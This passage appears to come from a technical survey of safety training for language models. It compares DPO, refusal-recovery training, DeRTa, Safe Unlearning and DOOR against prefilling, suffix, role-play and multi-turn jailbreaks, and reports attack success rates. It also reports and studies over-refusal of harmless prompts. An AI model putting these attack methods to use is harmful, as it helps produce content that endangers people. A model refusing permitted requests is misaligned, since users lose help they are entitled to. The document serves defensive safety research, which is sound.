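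DPO's preferred answer can cancel the squeezing, but only where both answers share a context. A refusal and a harmful answer that differ from the first word share a context only at the first token. At every later position in the harmful answer, no preferred token balances the penalty. The most likely token there is probably another harmful one, since the context already contains the start of a harmful answer. DPO could therefore make refusal more likely at the start and compliance more certain once a harmful answer has begun. This follows from the mechanism, but Ren and Sutherland did not test it on refusals.

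The researchers found the squeezing effect when they trained Pythia models (410 million to 2.8 billion parameters) and Qwen1.5 models (0.5 and 1.8 billion) with DPO on general preference data. Preferred answers, rejected answers, rephrasings of both and unrelated sentences all eventually lost probability. That probability moved to the model's top choice at each position, and the summed log probability of these choices rose from −113 to −63 in the run they describe. Longer training on the preferred answers before DPO strengthened the effect because it concentrated more probability on the model's top choices.

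### Remedies

Razin and colleagues compared three changes to the DPO training that had reduced refusals. The table shows the average change in the log probability of the preferred answers.

| Training | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | −59.2 | −48.1 |
| DPO with an added likelihood term | +20.2 | +28.6 |
| DPO on the 5% least similar pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 |
| DPO on gold pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 |

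The likelihood term is ordinary cross-entropy on the preferred answer. It directly opposes the fall in that answer's probability, and in this test it also stopped the fall in refusals. But it leaves the penalty on the other refusal in place, and it acts only in contexts from the preferred answer, so it doesn't directly protect against squeezing partway through a harmful answer.

Filtering raised refusal rates more than the likelihood term did, even though the researchers had tuned the term's weight for the highest refusal rate. They kept only the pairs with the lowest CHES scores, about 18 of the 370. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs gave similar results, but refusal rates fell again when they kept more. The preferred answers still lost probability after filtering, so the method did not stop displacement. Presumably the probability went to other refusals, which would make the displacement benign.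 The log probability of a single refusal is therefore a poor measure of how often a model refuses.

Filtering by CHES score should account for answer length. Hidden representations in current models nearly always have positive dot products with each other, so a long rejected answer tends to get a high score whatever its content. Harmful answers are often longer than refusals, so filtering by the uncorrected score could discard the pairs that safety training needs. Razin and colleagues used a length-corrected version. Even a perfect similarity filter would not prevent squeezing, because a harmful answer can be both very different from a refusal and very unlikely.

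Computing the penalty on the model's own current outputs addresses squeezing more directly. An answer the model has just generated usually consists of tokens to which it assigns high probability, and Ren and Sutherland argue that penalising these does less damage. But the model also generated the pairs that reduced refusals, before training began. A model that usually refuses will mostly produce pairs of refusals, which the CHES filter removes. Safety training would need both fresh answers and a rule that only harmful ones can be penalised. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* extends the analysis to a reinforcement learning method that trains on fresh answers, and still proposes a score to find damaging tokens before each update.

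Ren and Sutherland tested a different remedy on Qwen1.5-1.8B. They first trained the model on both the preferred and the rejected answers, so that the rejected ones were no longer unlikely when DPO began. After four passes of DPO, two judge models rated its responses to ordinary assistant dialogues better than those from the usual procedure in 69% and 60% of comparisons. Applied to safety, the method would first teach a model to write harmful answers and then rely on DPO to undo it, which doesn't seem worth the risk.

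Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *TAB-PO*, protect individual tokens of the preferred answer. They add this term to the DPO loss:

λ · average of −log p(yₜ⁺) over the preferred tokens with p(yₜ⁺) < τ

They set λ to 0.5 and τ to 0.87, so a preferred token with probability 0.40 gets an extra push, while one at 0.95 does not. The rule depends only on the token's current probability, so it also acts on tokens that were always below 0.87 and whose probability has not fallen.

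TAB-PO was tested on a difficult case, in which the preferred and rejected answers are nearly identical. The task is to extract labelled information from text, and the two answers may differ in only one label. On a 100-point measure of labelling accuracy for a set of patient messages, Llama-3.1-8B scored 79.10 before preference training, 79.35 after DPO and 82.99 after TAB-PO. DPOP, an earlier DPO variant that also supports the preferred answer, scored 79.43. TAB-PO's results depend heavily on the threshold τ. Lowering it to 0.25 in a smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, cut the score from 80.49 to 61.58.

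These results support protecting tokens that must be exactly right, but a good refusal can begin with "Sorry", "I can't" or "This would be illegal", so any one of these openings doesn't have to have a probability of 0.87. TAB-PO would push the model towards whichever wording the training data used and penalise harmless changes of wording. Like the likelihood term, it has no direct effect on the model's predictions once a harmful answer has begun. Fodeh and colleagues did not test refusals.

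Another approach changes how DPO penalises distance from the reference model. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) derives a condition that a loss must meet to resist displacement, though meeting it may not be enough. The paper's own loss, SquaredPO, reduces displacement in practice, but the main tests used one model and one dataset.

| Remedy | Similar pairs | Penalties on unlikely tokens | Tested on refusals |
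|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood term | Offsets the loss | No direct protection in the rejected answer | Yes |
| CHES filter | Removes them | No | Yes |
| Model's own current outputs | May produce more of them | Reduces them | Not by Ren and Sutherland |
| TAB-PO | Restores preferred tokens below a threshold | No direct protection in the rejected answer | No |

### Over-refusal and harmless uses of the same words

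*Discern Truth from Falsehood* traces over-refusal to the way training on one prompt affects the model's response to another. The effect is roughly proportional to the similarity between the two prompts' gradients. This similarity was high between harmful prompts and harmless ones that sound toxic, and it stayed high throughout training. The model learned to refuse without learning to tell the two kinds of prompt apart.

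The researchers fine-tuned three base models on 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 refusals. For part of the training, Qwen2.5-1.5B had about a 10% probability of refusing even plainly harmless prompts. To counter this, they added a stage before this fine-tuning that pushes apart the model's internal representations of harmful and harmless prompts. The table compares ordinary refusal training with the two-stage method.

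| Model | Harmless OR-Bench prompts answered | Safe answers to harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 72% → 83% | 72% → 81% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34% → 71% | 95% → 94% |
| Llama-3-8B | 59% → 85% | 93% → 91% |

Adding the harmless prompts to ordinary training helped less. It raised the share of prompts answered to 53% on Qwen2.5-7B and made no difference on Llama-3-8B. The extra stage lowered Llama-3-8B's accuracy on one set of science questions from 56% to 51%. The test identified refusals by their wording, so an evasive reply could be counted as an answer.

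This evidence comes from training on refusals, not from token penalties. The effects of a penalty should also spread through shared parameters, and Lu and colleagues did find that over-refusal rose along with safety when their models were trained only on penalised harmful answers.

In principle, a penalty that depends on context can make "kill" unlikely in instructions for violence while leaving it likely in advice about a Python process. But in the simple classifier of Ren and Sutherland, changing a token's logit in one context also changes it in another, in proportion to the dot product of the two contexts' representations. Suppose a penalty lowers the logit of "kill" by 1 in a harmful context, and ignore changes to other logits. If 90% of that change carries over to a harmless context where "kill" has a probability of 0.50, the probability falls to 0.29. If only 10% carries over, it falls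 to 0.48.

The penalty should spare harmless uses of the same words if the model already represents harmful and harmless contexts differently, or if training also rewards those words in harmless contexts. The dialogue experiment of Li, Roller and colleagues included such examples, and their model learned to avoid "I love running" only after the speaker had said the opposite. Training on a few hundred harmful answers with no harmless counterparts would protect harmless uses much less. Wrong labels and penalties on ordinary words add to the damage, which may be why Wang and colleagues' penalty left their model slightly worse at predicting non-toxic text than masking did.

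*Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) presents a more recent method, meant to correct over-refusal without increasing the model's tendency to refuse. The method takes the training update from harmless prompts that the model wrongly refuses and removes the part along directions associated with refusal. The paper proves that, under a checkable condition, a small step with this modified update leaves the model less inclined to refuse those prompts than the unmodified update would.

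None of these methods can separate harmful from harmless uses when the context is identical. If two people send the same question and only one of them means harm, any penalty on the answer applies to both.

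## Does the training reach beyond the first words of an answer?

Ordinary safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer. Training a model to refuse partway through a harmful answer extends the effect, but the protection weakens as the harmful text gets longer. In one test, models trained this way refused only about 40% of the time after 500 harmful tokens. Directly penalizing individual tokens has also made short prefilling attacks much less successful, though the experiments don't separate the effect of the penalty from the effect of the rest of the training.

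### Shallow alignment

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, introduced the term "shallow safety alignment" and a way to measure it. They took the 330 harmful requests in HEx-PHI, a safety benchmark, and generated a harmful answer to each with a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo. They then gave a safety-trained model and its base model the same request and the same first k − 1 tokens of the harmful answer, and compared their predictions for token k. With p for the safety-trained model's probabilities and b for the base model's, the difference is the KL divergence

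D(k) = Σᵥ p(v) log( p(v) / b(v) )

where v runs over the vocabulary. Suppose the base model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.60 as the first token, "Sorry" 0.10 and everything else 0.30, while the safety-trained model gives them 0.02, 0.95 and 0.03. The divergence is then about 2.0. If the two models make identical predictions later in the answer, it is zero there.

For both Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, the divergence between the safety-trained model and the base model, which has had no safety training, was much higher at the first few tokens of a harmful answer than later. Once the answer is under way, the two models predict nearly the same next tokens.

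A few tokens can be enough to make a model look safe. The base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of test requests, but to only 2.1% when Qi and colleagues started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot". For Gemma-7B, the share fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Base models have already learned from ordinary text how a refusal continues, so safety training only has to make the opening more likely.

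The same shortcut leaves the model open to prefilling attacks. Llama-2-7B-Chat almost never answers these requests harmfully by itself, but it produced harmful content 42.1% of the time when the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and 57.0% of the time when they supplied 40.

### Why later tokens change less

The lack of harmful openings in the training data is enough to explain why ordinary refusal training mostly affects the first words of an answer. Qi and colleagues make a similar point about reinforcement learning, which scores answers that the model writes itself. Once the model nearly always opens with a refusal, it gets almost no training on what to do after a harmful opening.

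DPO needs a different explanation, since its rejected answers contain harmful text at every position. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning* that the training signal weakens along the answer. They attribute this to later tokens depending on a longer context, which dilutes their gradients, and to early tokens influencing all the predictions that follow.

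Neither reason is convincing as it stands. During training, a transformer (the type of network behind these models) processes all positions of an answer at once and with the same number of layers, so the loss on a late token doesn't pass back through more steps than the loss on an early one. Early tokens do influence later predictions, but all positions share the same parameters, so early tokens have no separate set that could receive more of the signal. Bach and colleagues define a measure of gradient size at each position but report no values for it.

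A more plausible explanation, from Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, is that later tokens are easier to predict. Cross-entropy pushes the target token's logit up with a force of 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token, and DPO's push on a rejected token contains the same factor. The factor is 0.90 for a first token with a probability of 0.10, but only 0.05 for a later token with a probability of 0.95. Lyu and colleagues prove that if the base model is nearly certain of every later token, a limited amount of training with either loss barely changes its later predictions.

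Lyu and colleagues' measurements fit this assumption only loosely. In base versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the average probability of the next token in both refusals and harmful answers rose sharply after the first few positions but levelled off at around 0.5, where the push is still half its maximum. They accept that this is a weaker version of the property they assume.

Qi and colleagues measured gradients by position when fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat to produce harmful answers rather than suppress them. Using 100 harmful answers, they found that the gradients were largest at the first few tokens, where the loss was also highest. This led them to propose a loss that limits how much the model's predictions for those tokens change during later fine-tuning. The measurements suggest that gradient size depends on how unlikely a token is under the model, and that position matters mainly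 because the unlikely tokens come first.

In a third account, *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, Young (2026) proves that when training scores the harm of a whole answer, the gradient concentrates on the positions that determine whether the answer is harmful and vanishes beyond them. If the first 20 tokens make an answer count as harmful whatever comes next, no choice at token 21 can change its score, so the gradient there is zero.

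Lyu and colleagues' explanation doesn't apply to the unlikelihood loss, which pushes down each negative token with a strength equal to the token's probability. It should therefore act most strongly on the late, high-probability tokens that DPO barely affects. PT-ALIGN applies such a penalty to the later tokens of toxic answers, but its test with AutoDAN doesn't show at which position the model learned to refuse.

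### Training refusals that follow a harmful opening

Qi and colleagues deepened the training by adding the missing contexts. Each of their "safety recovery examples" consists of a harmful request x, the first k tokens of a harmful answer h, and then a refusal r. The text breaks off in the middle of the harmful answer and isn't coherent, which is why such examples do not occur in ordinary training data. The loss is

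loss = −0.2 log P(r | x, h₁ … h_k) − 0.8 log P(y′ | x′)

The second term trains the model on harmless requests x′ with its own earlier answers y′ to preserve its ordinary behaviour. Half the time k is zero, which gives a normal refusal example. Otherwise the method draws k at random from 1 to 100.

With only 256 harmful requests, this training made Llama-2-7B-Chat much more resistant to prefilling, and somewhat more resistant to other attacks.

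| Attack success on Llama-2-7B-Chat | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful opening of 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Harmful opening of 10 tokens | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| Harmful opening of 20 tokens | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| Harmful opening of 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimised suffix, HEx-PHI requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Optimised suffix, AdvBench requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Changed sampling settings, HEx-PHI requests | 54.9% | 11.3% |

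The training slightly reduced performance on ordinary instructions, where the model's win rate against an older OpenAI model fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. A few hundred examples were enough to teach the model to begin a refusal up to 100 tokens into an answer, which is evidence against the idea that training signals inherently fade with position.

After the training, the divergence from the base model was much higher at later positions too. Any change in a model's predictions raises the divergence, so a high value does not prove that the model is safer. A comparison with harmless text makes the measure more informative. *SAVeR²* (2026), which trains models to reason about safety before they answer, reports that the divergence stays high throughout answers on a safety dataset but very low on a general one.

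Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2024), in *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe*, went further with a method called DeRTa. They had found that when LLaMA3-8B-Instruct and LLaMA3-70B-Instruct refuse, the refusal wording appears within the first five tokens 99.5% of the time. Their loss has two parts:

loss = −log P(r | x, h₁ … h_k) − Σₜ log p("sorry" | x, h₁ … hₜ₋₁)

The first part works like a safety recovery example, with a random k that can be as large as the length of the whole harmful answer. The second part makes "sorry" the target at every position of the harmful answer, so a 200-token answer trains the model to switch to a refusal at 200 positions, while a recovery example trains it to switch at one.

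Neither method uses negative tokens, so harmful tokens lose probability only because they are not the target, as "Certainly" does in ordinary refusal training. Cross-entropy can still push them down as hard as an explicit penalty would. If, partway through a harmful answer, the next harmful token has a probability of 0.90 and "sorry" has 0.001, cross-entropy on "sorry" and the unlikelihood loss on the harmful token both push the harmful token's logit down with a gradient of magnitude 0.90. But cross-entropy pushes the logit of "sorry" up with a gradient of magnitude 0.999, compared with only 0.009 for unlikelihood. Unlikelihood would probably shift most of the freed probability to other harmful continuations.

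This weakens the case for using only a penalty in the middle of an answer. DeRTa avoids having to find an alternative to each harmful token by using the same alternative at every position.

Yuan and colleagues tested the two parts separately on LLaMA3-70B, a base model they trained on ordinary instructions and 3,000 harmful requests. They used six attacks, including one that rewrites the request as a programming task and another that presents it as plain text to complete instead of as a chat.

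| Training of LLaMA3-70B | Programming task | Text to complete | Average of six attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals after the request only | 87.5% | 90.5% | 72.5% |
| DPO on refusals and harmful answers | 87.5% | 85.0% | 60.9% |
| Refusals after a harmful opening | 88.0% | 25.0% | 47.3% |
| "Sorry" at every position | 28.0% | 5.0% | 14.6% |
| Both parts of DeRTa | 21.5% | 4.0% | 8.8% |

Training on refusals that follow a harmful opening helped greatly against an attack that led the model to continue a text, but not at all against one that disguised the request as code. Training the model to predict "sorry" at every position in a harmful answer helped against both. DPO used the same harmful answers but did much worse, so training on harmful text is not enough by itself. DPO probably did worse because it gives one training signal for the whole answer and doesn't specify what the model should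 write instead once the answer has begun, though its results also depend on settings such as β.

Models trained with DeRTa often refuse partway through an answer. With ordinary safety training, over 80% of refusals started at the beginning of the answer, compared with about half for DeRTa and its variants. When "sorry" was the target at every position, 22.3% of safe answers contained the word only after the 30th token. On one role-play attack, DeRTa defended against 79 of the 82 requests that had defeated ordinary training, but in 41 of those cases the model began a harmful answer before stopping. Thirty tokens of a harmful answer are usually less useful than a complete one, but a reader may still learn something from them.

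DeRTa had little effect on helpfulness, which averaged 81.4 against 81.9 for ordinary safety training. The helpfulness tests covered mathematics, general knowledge and everyday instructions, so they would not reveal a tendency to say "sorry" partway through harmless answers about sensitive subjects.

### Penalising the tokens a base model favours

Bach and colleagues penalise tokens directly. They call a token base-favoured if the base model gives it a higher probability than the safety-trained model does in the same context. For each context in a harmful answer, they subtract the safety-trained model's logits from the base model's and select the 100 tokens with the largest differences.

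By their definition, base-favoured tokens are better read as signs that safety training worked than as signs that it is unfinished, which is how the researchers treat them. If safety training lowers the probability of "Sure" from 0.60 to 0.02, then "Sure" is base-favoured because the training worked. Where safety training has changed nothing, no token is base-favoured. The researchers' counts fit this reading. In harmful contexts they found about 45 base-favoured tokens at the first positions, where safety training changes the most, and about 35 after the 15th. The longer version of the paper, *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, also reports that the most common of these tokens became more frequent after the new training, though they should have become less frequent if they were signs of unfinished learning.

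The tokens are also rarely harmful in themselves. For Llama-3-8B, the most common was the end-of-text marker, and the next most common were an opening square bracket and line breaks. Others included quotation marks, slashes and words such as "Why" and "Make". One reason may be that the selection rule ranks tokens by the difference in logits, which is the same as ranking them by the ratio of their probabilities under the two models. A token whose probability falls from one in a million to one in a hundred million therefore ranks above "Sure" in the example, although both models would almost never write it.

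Still, the difference between the two models seems to contain something useful. Before any training, Bach and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the logits of base-favoured tokens while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was writing, in proportion to each token's difference in logits. The success rate of a prefilling attack with four-token openings fell from 47.5% to 0.2%. Most benchmark scores changed little, though ToxiGen, which tests the recognition of toxic statements, fell from 53.3 to 48.6. Some of the punctuation may matter more than it seems to, because a line break, for example, often comes between the opening of a harmful answer and its first step.

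This approach needs both models to run at once, so the researchers built the penalty into training. Leaving out the constants, the loss is

loss = distillation + Σ z(v)²

where the sum runs over the 100 selected tokens and z(v) is the logit in the model being trained. Distillation trains a model to match the predictions of another model, the teacher.

The squared penalty can raise the logits of tokens it is meant to suppress. Its gradient is 2z(v), so training pulls each logit towards zero, whether it is positive or negative. Suppose "Sure" has a logit of 6 and an opening bracket has a logit of −4, and a step moves each a tenth of the way to zero. "Sure" drops to 5.4, but the bracket rises to −3.6 and becomes more likely relative to tokens whose logits stay the same. Zero is also an arbitrary target, because adding 10 to every logit changes the penalty but leaves all the probabilities unchanged.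 Unlikelihood avoids both problems because it depends only on the token's probability.

The penalty is also small. With the constants in the longer version of the paper, a selected token with a logit of 10 gets a push of between 0.002 and 0.006. The unlikelihood loss would give a token with a probability of 0.5 a push of 0.5.

The teacher may therefore account for much of the effect. Its logits are

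z(teacher) = 1.2 z(safety-trained) − 0.2 z(base)

which moves every token a fifth further in the direction that safety training had already moved it. Suppose safety training lowered "Sure" from 6 to 4 and raised "Sorry" from 3 to 5. The teacher's logits are then 3.6 and 5.4, so "Sorry" goes from 2.7 times as likely as "Sure" to 6 times as likely. Matching this teacher would lower base-favoured tokens even without a penalty, and it has no trouble with negative logits.

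Bach and colleagues applied the penalty to 330 harmful answers and used mathematics problems for the distillation. They then tested four models with prefilling attacks on 384 harmful requests from AdvBench. Human judges decided which answers were harmful.

| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 23.0% | 0.5% | 45.0% → 44.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 90.1% | 14.8% | 68.0% → 68.9% |
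| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 85.9% | 44.3% | 71.8% → 71.8% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 96.1% | 16.4% | 73.0% → 72.7% |

These are large improvements with almost no loss of knowledge, although Qwen-2.5-7B remained easy to attack. The results show that the whole procedure works, but Bach and colleagues report no run with only the penalty or only the teacher, so we can't tell which part produced the improvements.

On Llama-2-7B-Chat, they also tested the refusal augmentation of Qi and colleagues, which uses no penalty. It reduced the success rate to 0.8%, or three harmful answers to 384 requests, compared with two for the new method. An optimised suffix succeeded 1.6% of the time after refusal augmentation and 0.4% after the new method, but the results varied too much between runs for this gap to mean much. This was the only model on which both methods were tested, and the penalty had no clear advantage over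 simply training the model to refuse.

The penalty does not specify what a model should write instead of a harmful continuation. Under attack, Qwen-3-8B, which can reason in text before it answers, gave 15 safe answers before the training and 321 after it. Of those 321, 196 included explicit reasoning about safety and 125 did not. In one example, the trained model began reasoning about the request from scratch after the harmful opening, and then refused.

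The attacks in these tests used short openings that agree to the request and restate it but contain no harmful instructions, so they test whether a model can recover from a bad first sentence. A model that passes might still fail after several paragraphs.

### Longer harmful openings

Protection weakens as the harmful text gets longer. Lyu and colleagues repeated Qi and colleagues' training on Llama-2-7B-Chat, but always with harmful openings of 50 tokens. Prefilling attacks then succeeded 3.8% of the time with 25 harmful tokens, 9.0% with 50, 13.2% with 75 and 20.9% with 100. Further training on ordinary refusals protected the model far less, leaving the rates between 75% and 84%.

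The position of the harmful text matters as well as its length. When harmful text appeared partway through a refusal, the model trained on harmful openings continued with harmful content in 18% to 34% of cases, depending on the length of the text. Lyu and colleagues then trained the model to return to its refusal after such text, which cut these rates to between 3% and 6%. However, the new training did no better than the old against harmful text at the start of an answer. Each model resisted best in the kind of context its training had covered.

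Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, tested whether models refuse much deeper into an answer. They fine-tuned a GPT model to produce harmful answers averaging more than 3,500 tokens, gave the first part of each answer to other models, and searched the next 50 tokens those models wrote for refusal wording. After 500 harmful tokens, models trained with Qi and colleagues' method refused only about 40% of the time. Large commercial models had the same weakness, with Claude Sonnet 4 refusing less than 25% of the time after 100 tokens.

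The researchers also checked whether the models' internal states still showed that the text was harmful. They inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into the middle of the answer, then trained a probe, a simple classifier, to tell harmful from harmless answers by the model's internal state at that marker. In another version, they used no probe but let the model write up to 20 tokens after the marker and looked for a refusal. The table shows the results for Gemma-2-9B on four sets of harmful requests.

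| Refused or detected after 500 harmful tokens | AdvBench | JailbreakBench | HEx-PHI | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 0.4% | 0.0% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| Trained on harmful openings | 58.1% | 56.0% | 47.0% | 61.3% |
| Marker inserted | 90.8% | 85.0% | 79.2% | 93.6% |
| Marker inserted, with probe | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.7% | 100.0% |

The probe was trained on only the first 500 tokens of each answer, but it detected nearly all the harmful text at 2,500 tokens. It flagged only 0.4% of XSTest's harmless prompts.

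The version without a probe is better evidence that the model could refuse, because the model wrote the refusals itself, with no change to its parameters. A probe can succeed by picking up information that the model never uses. The original Gemma-2-9B almost never refused 500 tokens into a harmful answer, but it usually did once the marker made that point look like the start of a new turn, so ordinary safety training had apparently tied refusal to the start of a turn.

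Probes worked less well on the internal state at the last token the model had written, the state it uses to predict the next token. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, harmful and harmless answers became harder to tell apart there as the text got longer, but easier to tell apart at the inserted marker. This may partly explain why it is hard to produce a refusal deep in an answer by training on next-token predictions.

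## Do jailbreaks that act on a whole conversation or answer evade it?

Attacks that spread a request over a conversation largely evade this kind of training. In the most direct test, on Llama-3-8B, training that combined refusals with a penalty on harmful answers cut the success rate of prefilling attacks from 54.7% to 3.4%, but it cut the success rate of multi-turn attacks only from 52.1% to 44.7%. Attacks that disguise a request within a single prompt are easier to stop, because they are usually meant to produce the same answer as the plain request, and a penalty on that answer can cover both.

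### Why such attacks should work

A token-level loss affects contexts outside its training examples only through shared parameters, so an attacker can try to evade the loss by changing the context. For example, if a model begins its answer to a harmful request with "Certainly" 60% of the time, lowering that token's logit by 5 reduces the probability to 1%. If a role-play version of the request also started at 60% and only a fifth of the logit change carries over, the probability there is still 36%.

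An attacker can also change the wording of the answer. A harmful answer written in another language or as computer code consists of different tokens, so the penalised ones may never appear.

The hardest case is a harmful task divided into parts. If a user asks for a pyramid scheme's plan piece by piece, each reply may look like part of a lawful business plan, which a model should help with. The earlier turns are still in the context, so a model could in principle learn to stop when its replies would together describe the scheme. It would need to train on conversations like this, but most studies of these losses train on single requests.

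Measurements inside models confirm that jailbreaks change the context a great deal. *Safe Unlearning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) plotted Vicuna-7B's internal states for harmful questions. Plain questions formed one cluster, while the same questions inside jailbreak prompts formed new ones. *JPU* (Wang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) studied a model after training meant to erase its harmful knowledge. In the middle layers, the parameters that mattered most for plain harmful requests had little overlap with those that mattered most for successful jailbreaks. Towards the last layers, however, the two kinds of request followed increasingly similar paths through the network.

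### Why they might fail

Zhang and colleagues base the opposing argument on that similarity. They argue that jailbreak prompts vary enormously but lead to related answers, which draw on the same knowledge and often use the same phrases, so a developer who suppresses the answers doesn't have to foresee the prompts.

They tested this without using any jailbreak prompts in training. They took 100 harmful questions from AdvBench and had ChatGPT write a refusal to each. They also sampled 20 harmful answers to each question from a Llama-3-8B model with its safeguards removed, and kept the five that differed most in wording. Finally, they added 500 harmless questions with helpful answers. The loss has three parts:

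loss = −log P(helpful answer) − θ log P(refusal) + α · NPO(harmful answer)

The constants θ and α set the weights. NPO scores a whole answer at once, so this is a sequence-level loss.

The test wrapped harmful questions in 20 jailbreak prompts, including role-play, claims of special permission and disguised formats. The table shows the results for 100 questions not in the training data, and over-refusal on the harmless prompts in XSTest.

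| | Vicuna-7B: attack success | Vicuna-7B: over-refusal | Mistral-7B: attack success | Mistral-7B: over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 82.6% | 8.0% | 79.8% | 3.6% |
| Without the NPO term | 68.6% | 30.0% | 38.5% | 26.4% |
| DPO | 11.9% | 37.2% | 14.5% | 13.2% |
| Safe Unlearning | 4.4% | 24.0% | 6.9% | 19.6% |

The second and last rows differ only in the NPO term, so comparing them shows the effect of making harmful answers less likely. That effect is very large. The model trained with the NPO term also over-refuses less than the one given refusal training alone, though still far more than before training. With only 20 training questions, the attack success rate on Vicuna-7B was 7.7%.

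The suppression also depended on context, as it must for the argument to hold. In a harmful answer to a question outside the training data, the probability of the word "suffering" fell from 0.998 to 0.00004. In an answer about unusual Christmas traditions, the probability of "Here" fell only slightly, from 0.950 to 0.934.

An attacker who tries many prompts would succeed more often than the table shows. Zhang and colleagues also measured the share of questions that drew an unsafe answer in at least one of 21 versions, one plain and 20 with jailbreak prompts. After Safe Unlearning, it was 45% for Vicuna-7B and 70% for Mistral-7B. Many of these answers agreed to help but didn't describe any harmful action, so the share of questions that yield answers useful to an attacker is probably lower.

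The argument is also weaker for some kinds of harm. Two sets of instructions for making a bomb share materials and steps, so suppressing one helps to suppress the other. But Zhang and colleagues compared two articles written to persuade readers that a genocide's death toll was exaggerated, and found different arguments in each. Also, each of the 20 jailbreak prompts is a single request for the full harmful answer, so the experiment provides little evidence about tasks divided over a conversation.

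Wang and colleagues later tested Safe Unlearning on two models that already had safety training, using a mixture of prompts from six jailbreak methods. The results were much less impressive.

| Success of mixed jailbreaks | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 21.15% | 16.43% |
| RSFT, safety fine-tuning without unlearning | 15.20% | 15.10% |
| Safe Unlearning | 13.45% | 15.65% |
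| JPU | 4.44% | 12.20% |

On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Safe Unlearning made almost no difference to the mixed attacks. It did better against single methods, cutting the success of AutoDAN's readable prompts on AdvBench requests from 18.65% to 7.12%, but RSFT cut it slightly further, to 6.54%. The results probably differ from those on Vicuna-7B partly because the Llama models already resisted most of the attacks. The remaining successes came from prompts that had got past earlier safety training, and these may be the ones least like a plain request.

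JPU, the method of Wang and colleagues, searches for jailbreaks that still work on the current model and trains the model to refuse them, rather than penalising harmful answers. It also pulls the model's internal states towards those of safe answers. The results suggest that training on the attacks themselves covers contexts that a penalty on plain harmful answers misses. They may exaggerate the advantage, because the training and test requests came from the same set of 50.

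### DOOR and W-DOOR

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, compared training with and without a penalty on harmful answers, and included multi-turn attacks. Their method, DOOR, has two terms:

loss = −log P(r | x, h₁ … h_k) + NPO(h)

Here x is a harmful request, r is a refusal and h is a harmful answer. The first term is Qi and colleagues' refusal training, which uses harmful openings of random length k. The second term applies NPO to the whole harmful answer.

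Zhao and colleagues got the harmful answers from a copy of the model, which they fine-tuned on 110 harmful examples until it complied with harmful requests. This copy answered 400 harmful prompts, the original model wrote the refusals, and the researchers checked each pair by hand. They also trained on 400 ordinary instructions and gave the loss on these four times the weight of the safety loss.

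W-DOOR adds weights to the tokens of the refusal:

w(t) = ( p_DPO(rₜ) / p₀(rₜ) )^(1/5)

The numerator is the token's probability under a model trained with DPO, and the denominator is its probability under the reference model. A refusal token that DPO training made 32 times more likely gets a weight of 2, and one whose probability didn't change gets 1. In practice, the weights emphasise words such as "cannot". They don't affect which harmful tokens the loss penalises, so W-DOOR doesn't test the rules for choosing negative tokens.

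The effect of DOOR's two terms on the first token of an answer is easy to work out. Let W again be the weight in NPO's gradient. If the refusal follows the bare request, one step changes the logits in proportion to:

on the refusal's first token: 1 − (1 − W) · p(refusal token)

on the harmful answer's first token: −W − (1 − W) · p(harmful token)

on any other token j: −(1 − W) · p(j)

At the start, W is 1 and the loss changes only the logits of the refusal token and the harmful token, as DPO does. As W falls towards zero, the loss becomes ordinary cross-entropy, which lowers the logits of all tokens except the refusal token. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this makes DOOR better than DPO against unfamiliar attacks. But this effect comes from the refusal term, and the penalty on harmful answers only weakens it.

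### Results on single prompts

The table shows attack success rates on Llama-3-8B. The prefilling attacks used openings of 3 to 25 tokens. The optimised suffixes came from the search program GCG, and the rewritten prompts came from AutoDAN.

| Llama-3-8B | Prefilling | Optimised suffix | Rewritten prompt | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.7% | 30.7% | 19.8% | 52.1% |
| DPO | 21.0% | 13.3% | 13.8% | 52.1% |
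| Refusal training alone | 7.1% | 14.3% | 13.6% | 51.1% |
| DOOR | 5.5% | 9.3% | 9.5% | 48.9% |
| W-DOOR | 3.4% | 9.3% | 8.8% | 44.7% |

Gemma-2-2B gave similar results, except on multi-turn attacks.

| Gemma-2-2B | Prefilling | Optimised suffix | Rewritten prompt | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.6% | 19.0% | 9.8% | 55.4% |
| DPO | 6.0% | 14.8% | 4.8% | 44.6% |
| Refusal training alone | 1.0% | 15.6% | 2.0% | 50.5% |
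| DOOR | 0.9% | 10.6% | 1.5% | 52.5% |
| W-DOOR | 0.5% | 10.3% | 2.0% | 34.7% |

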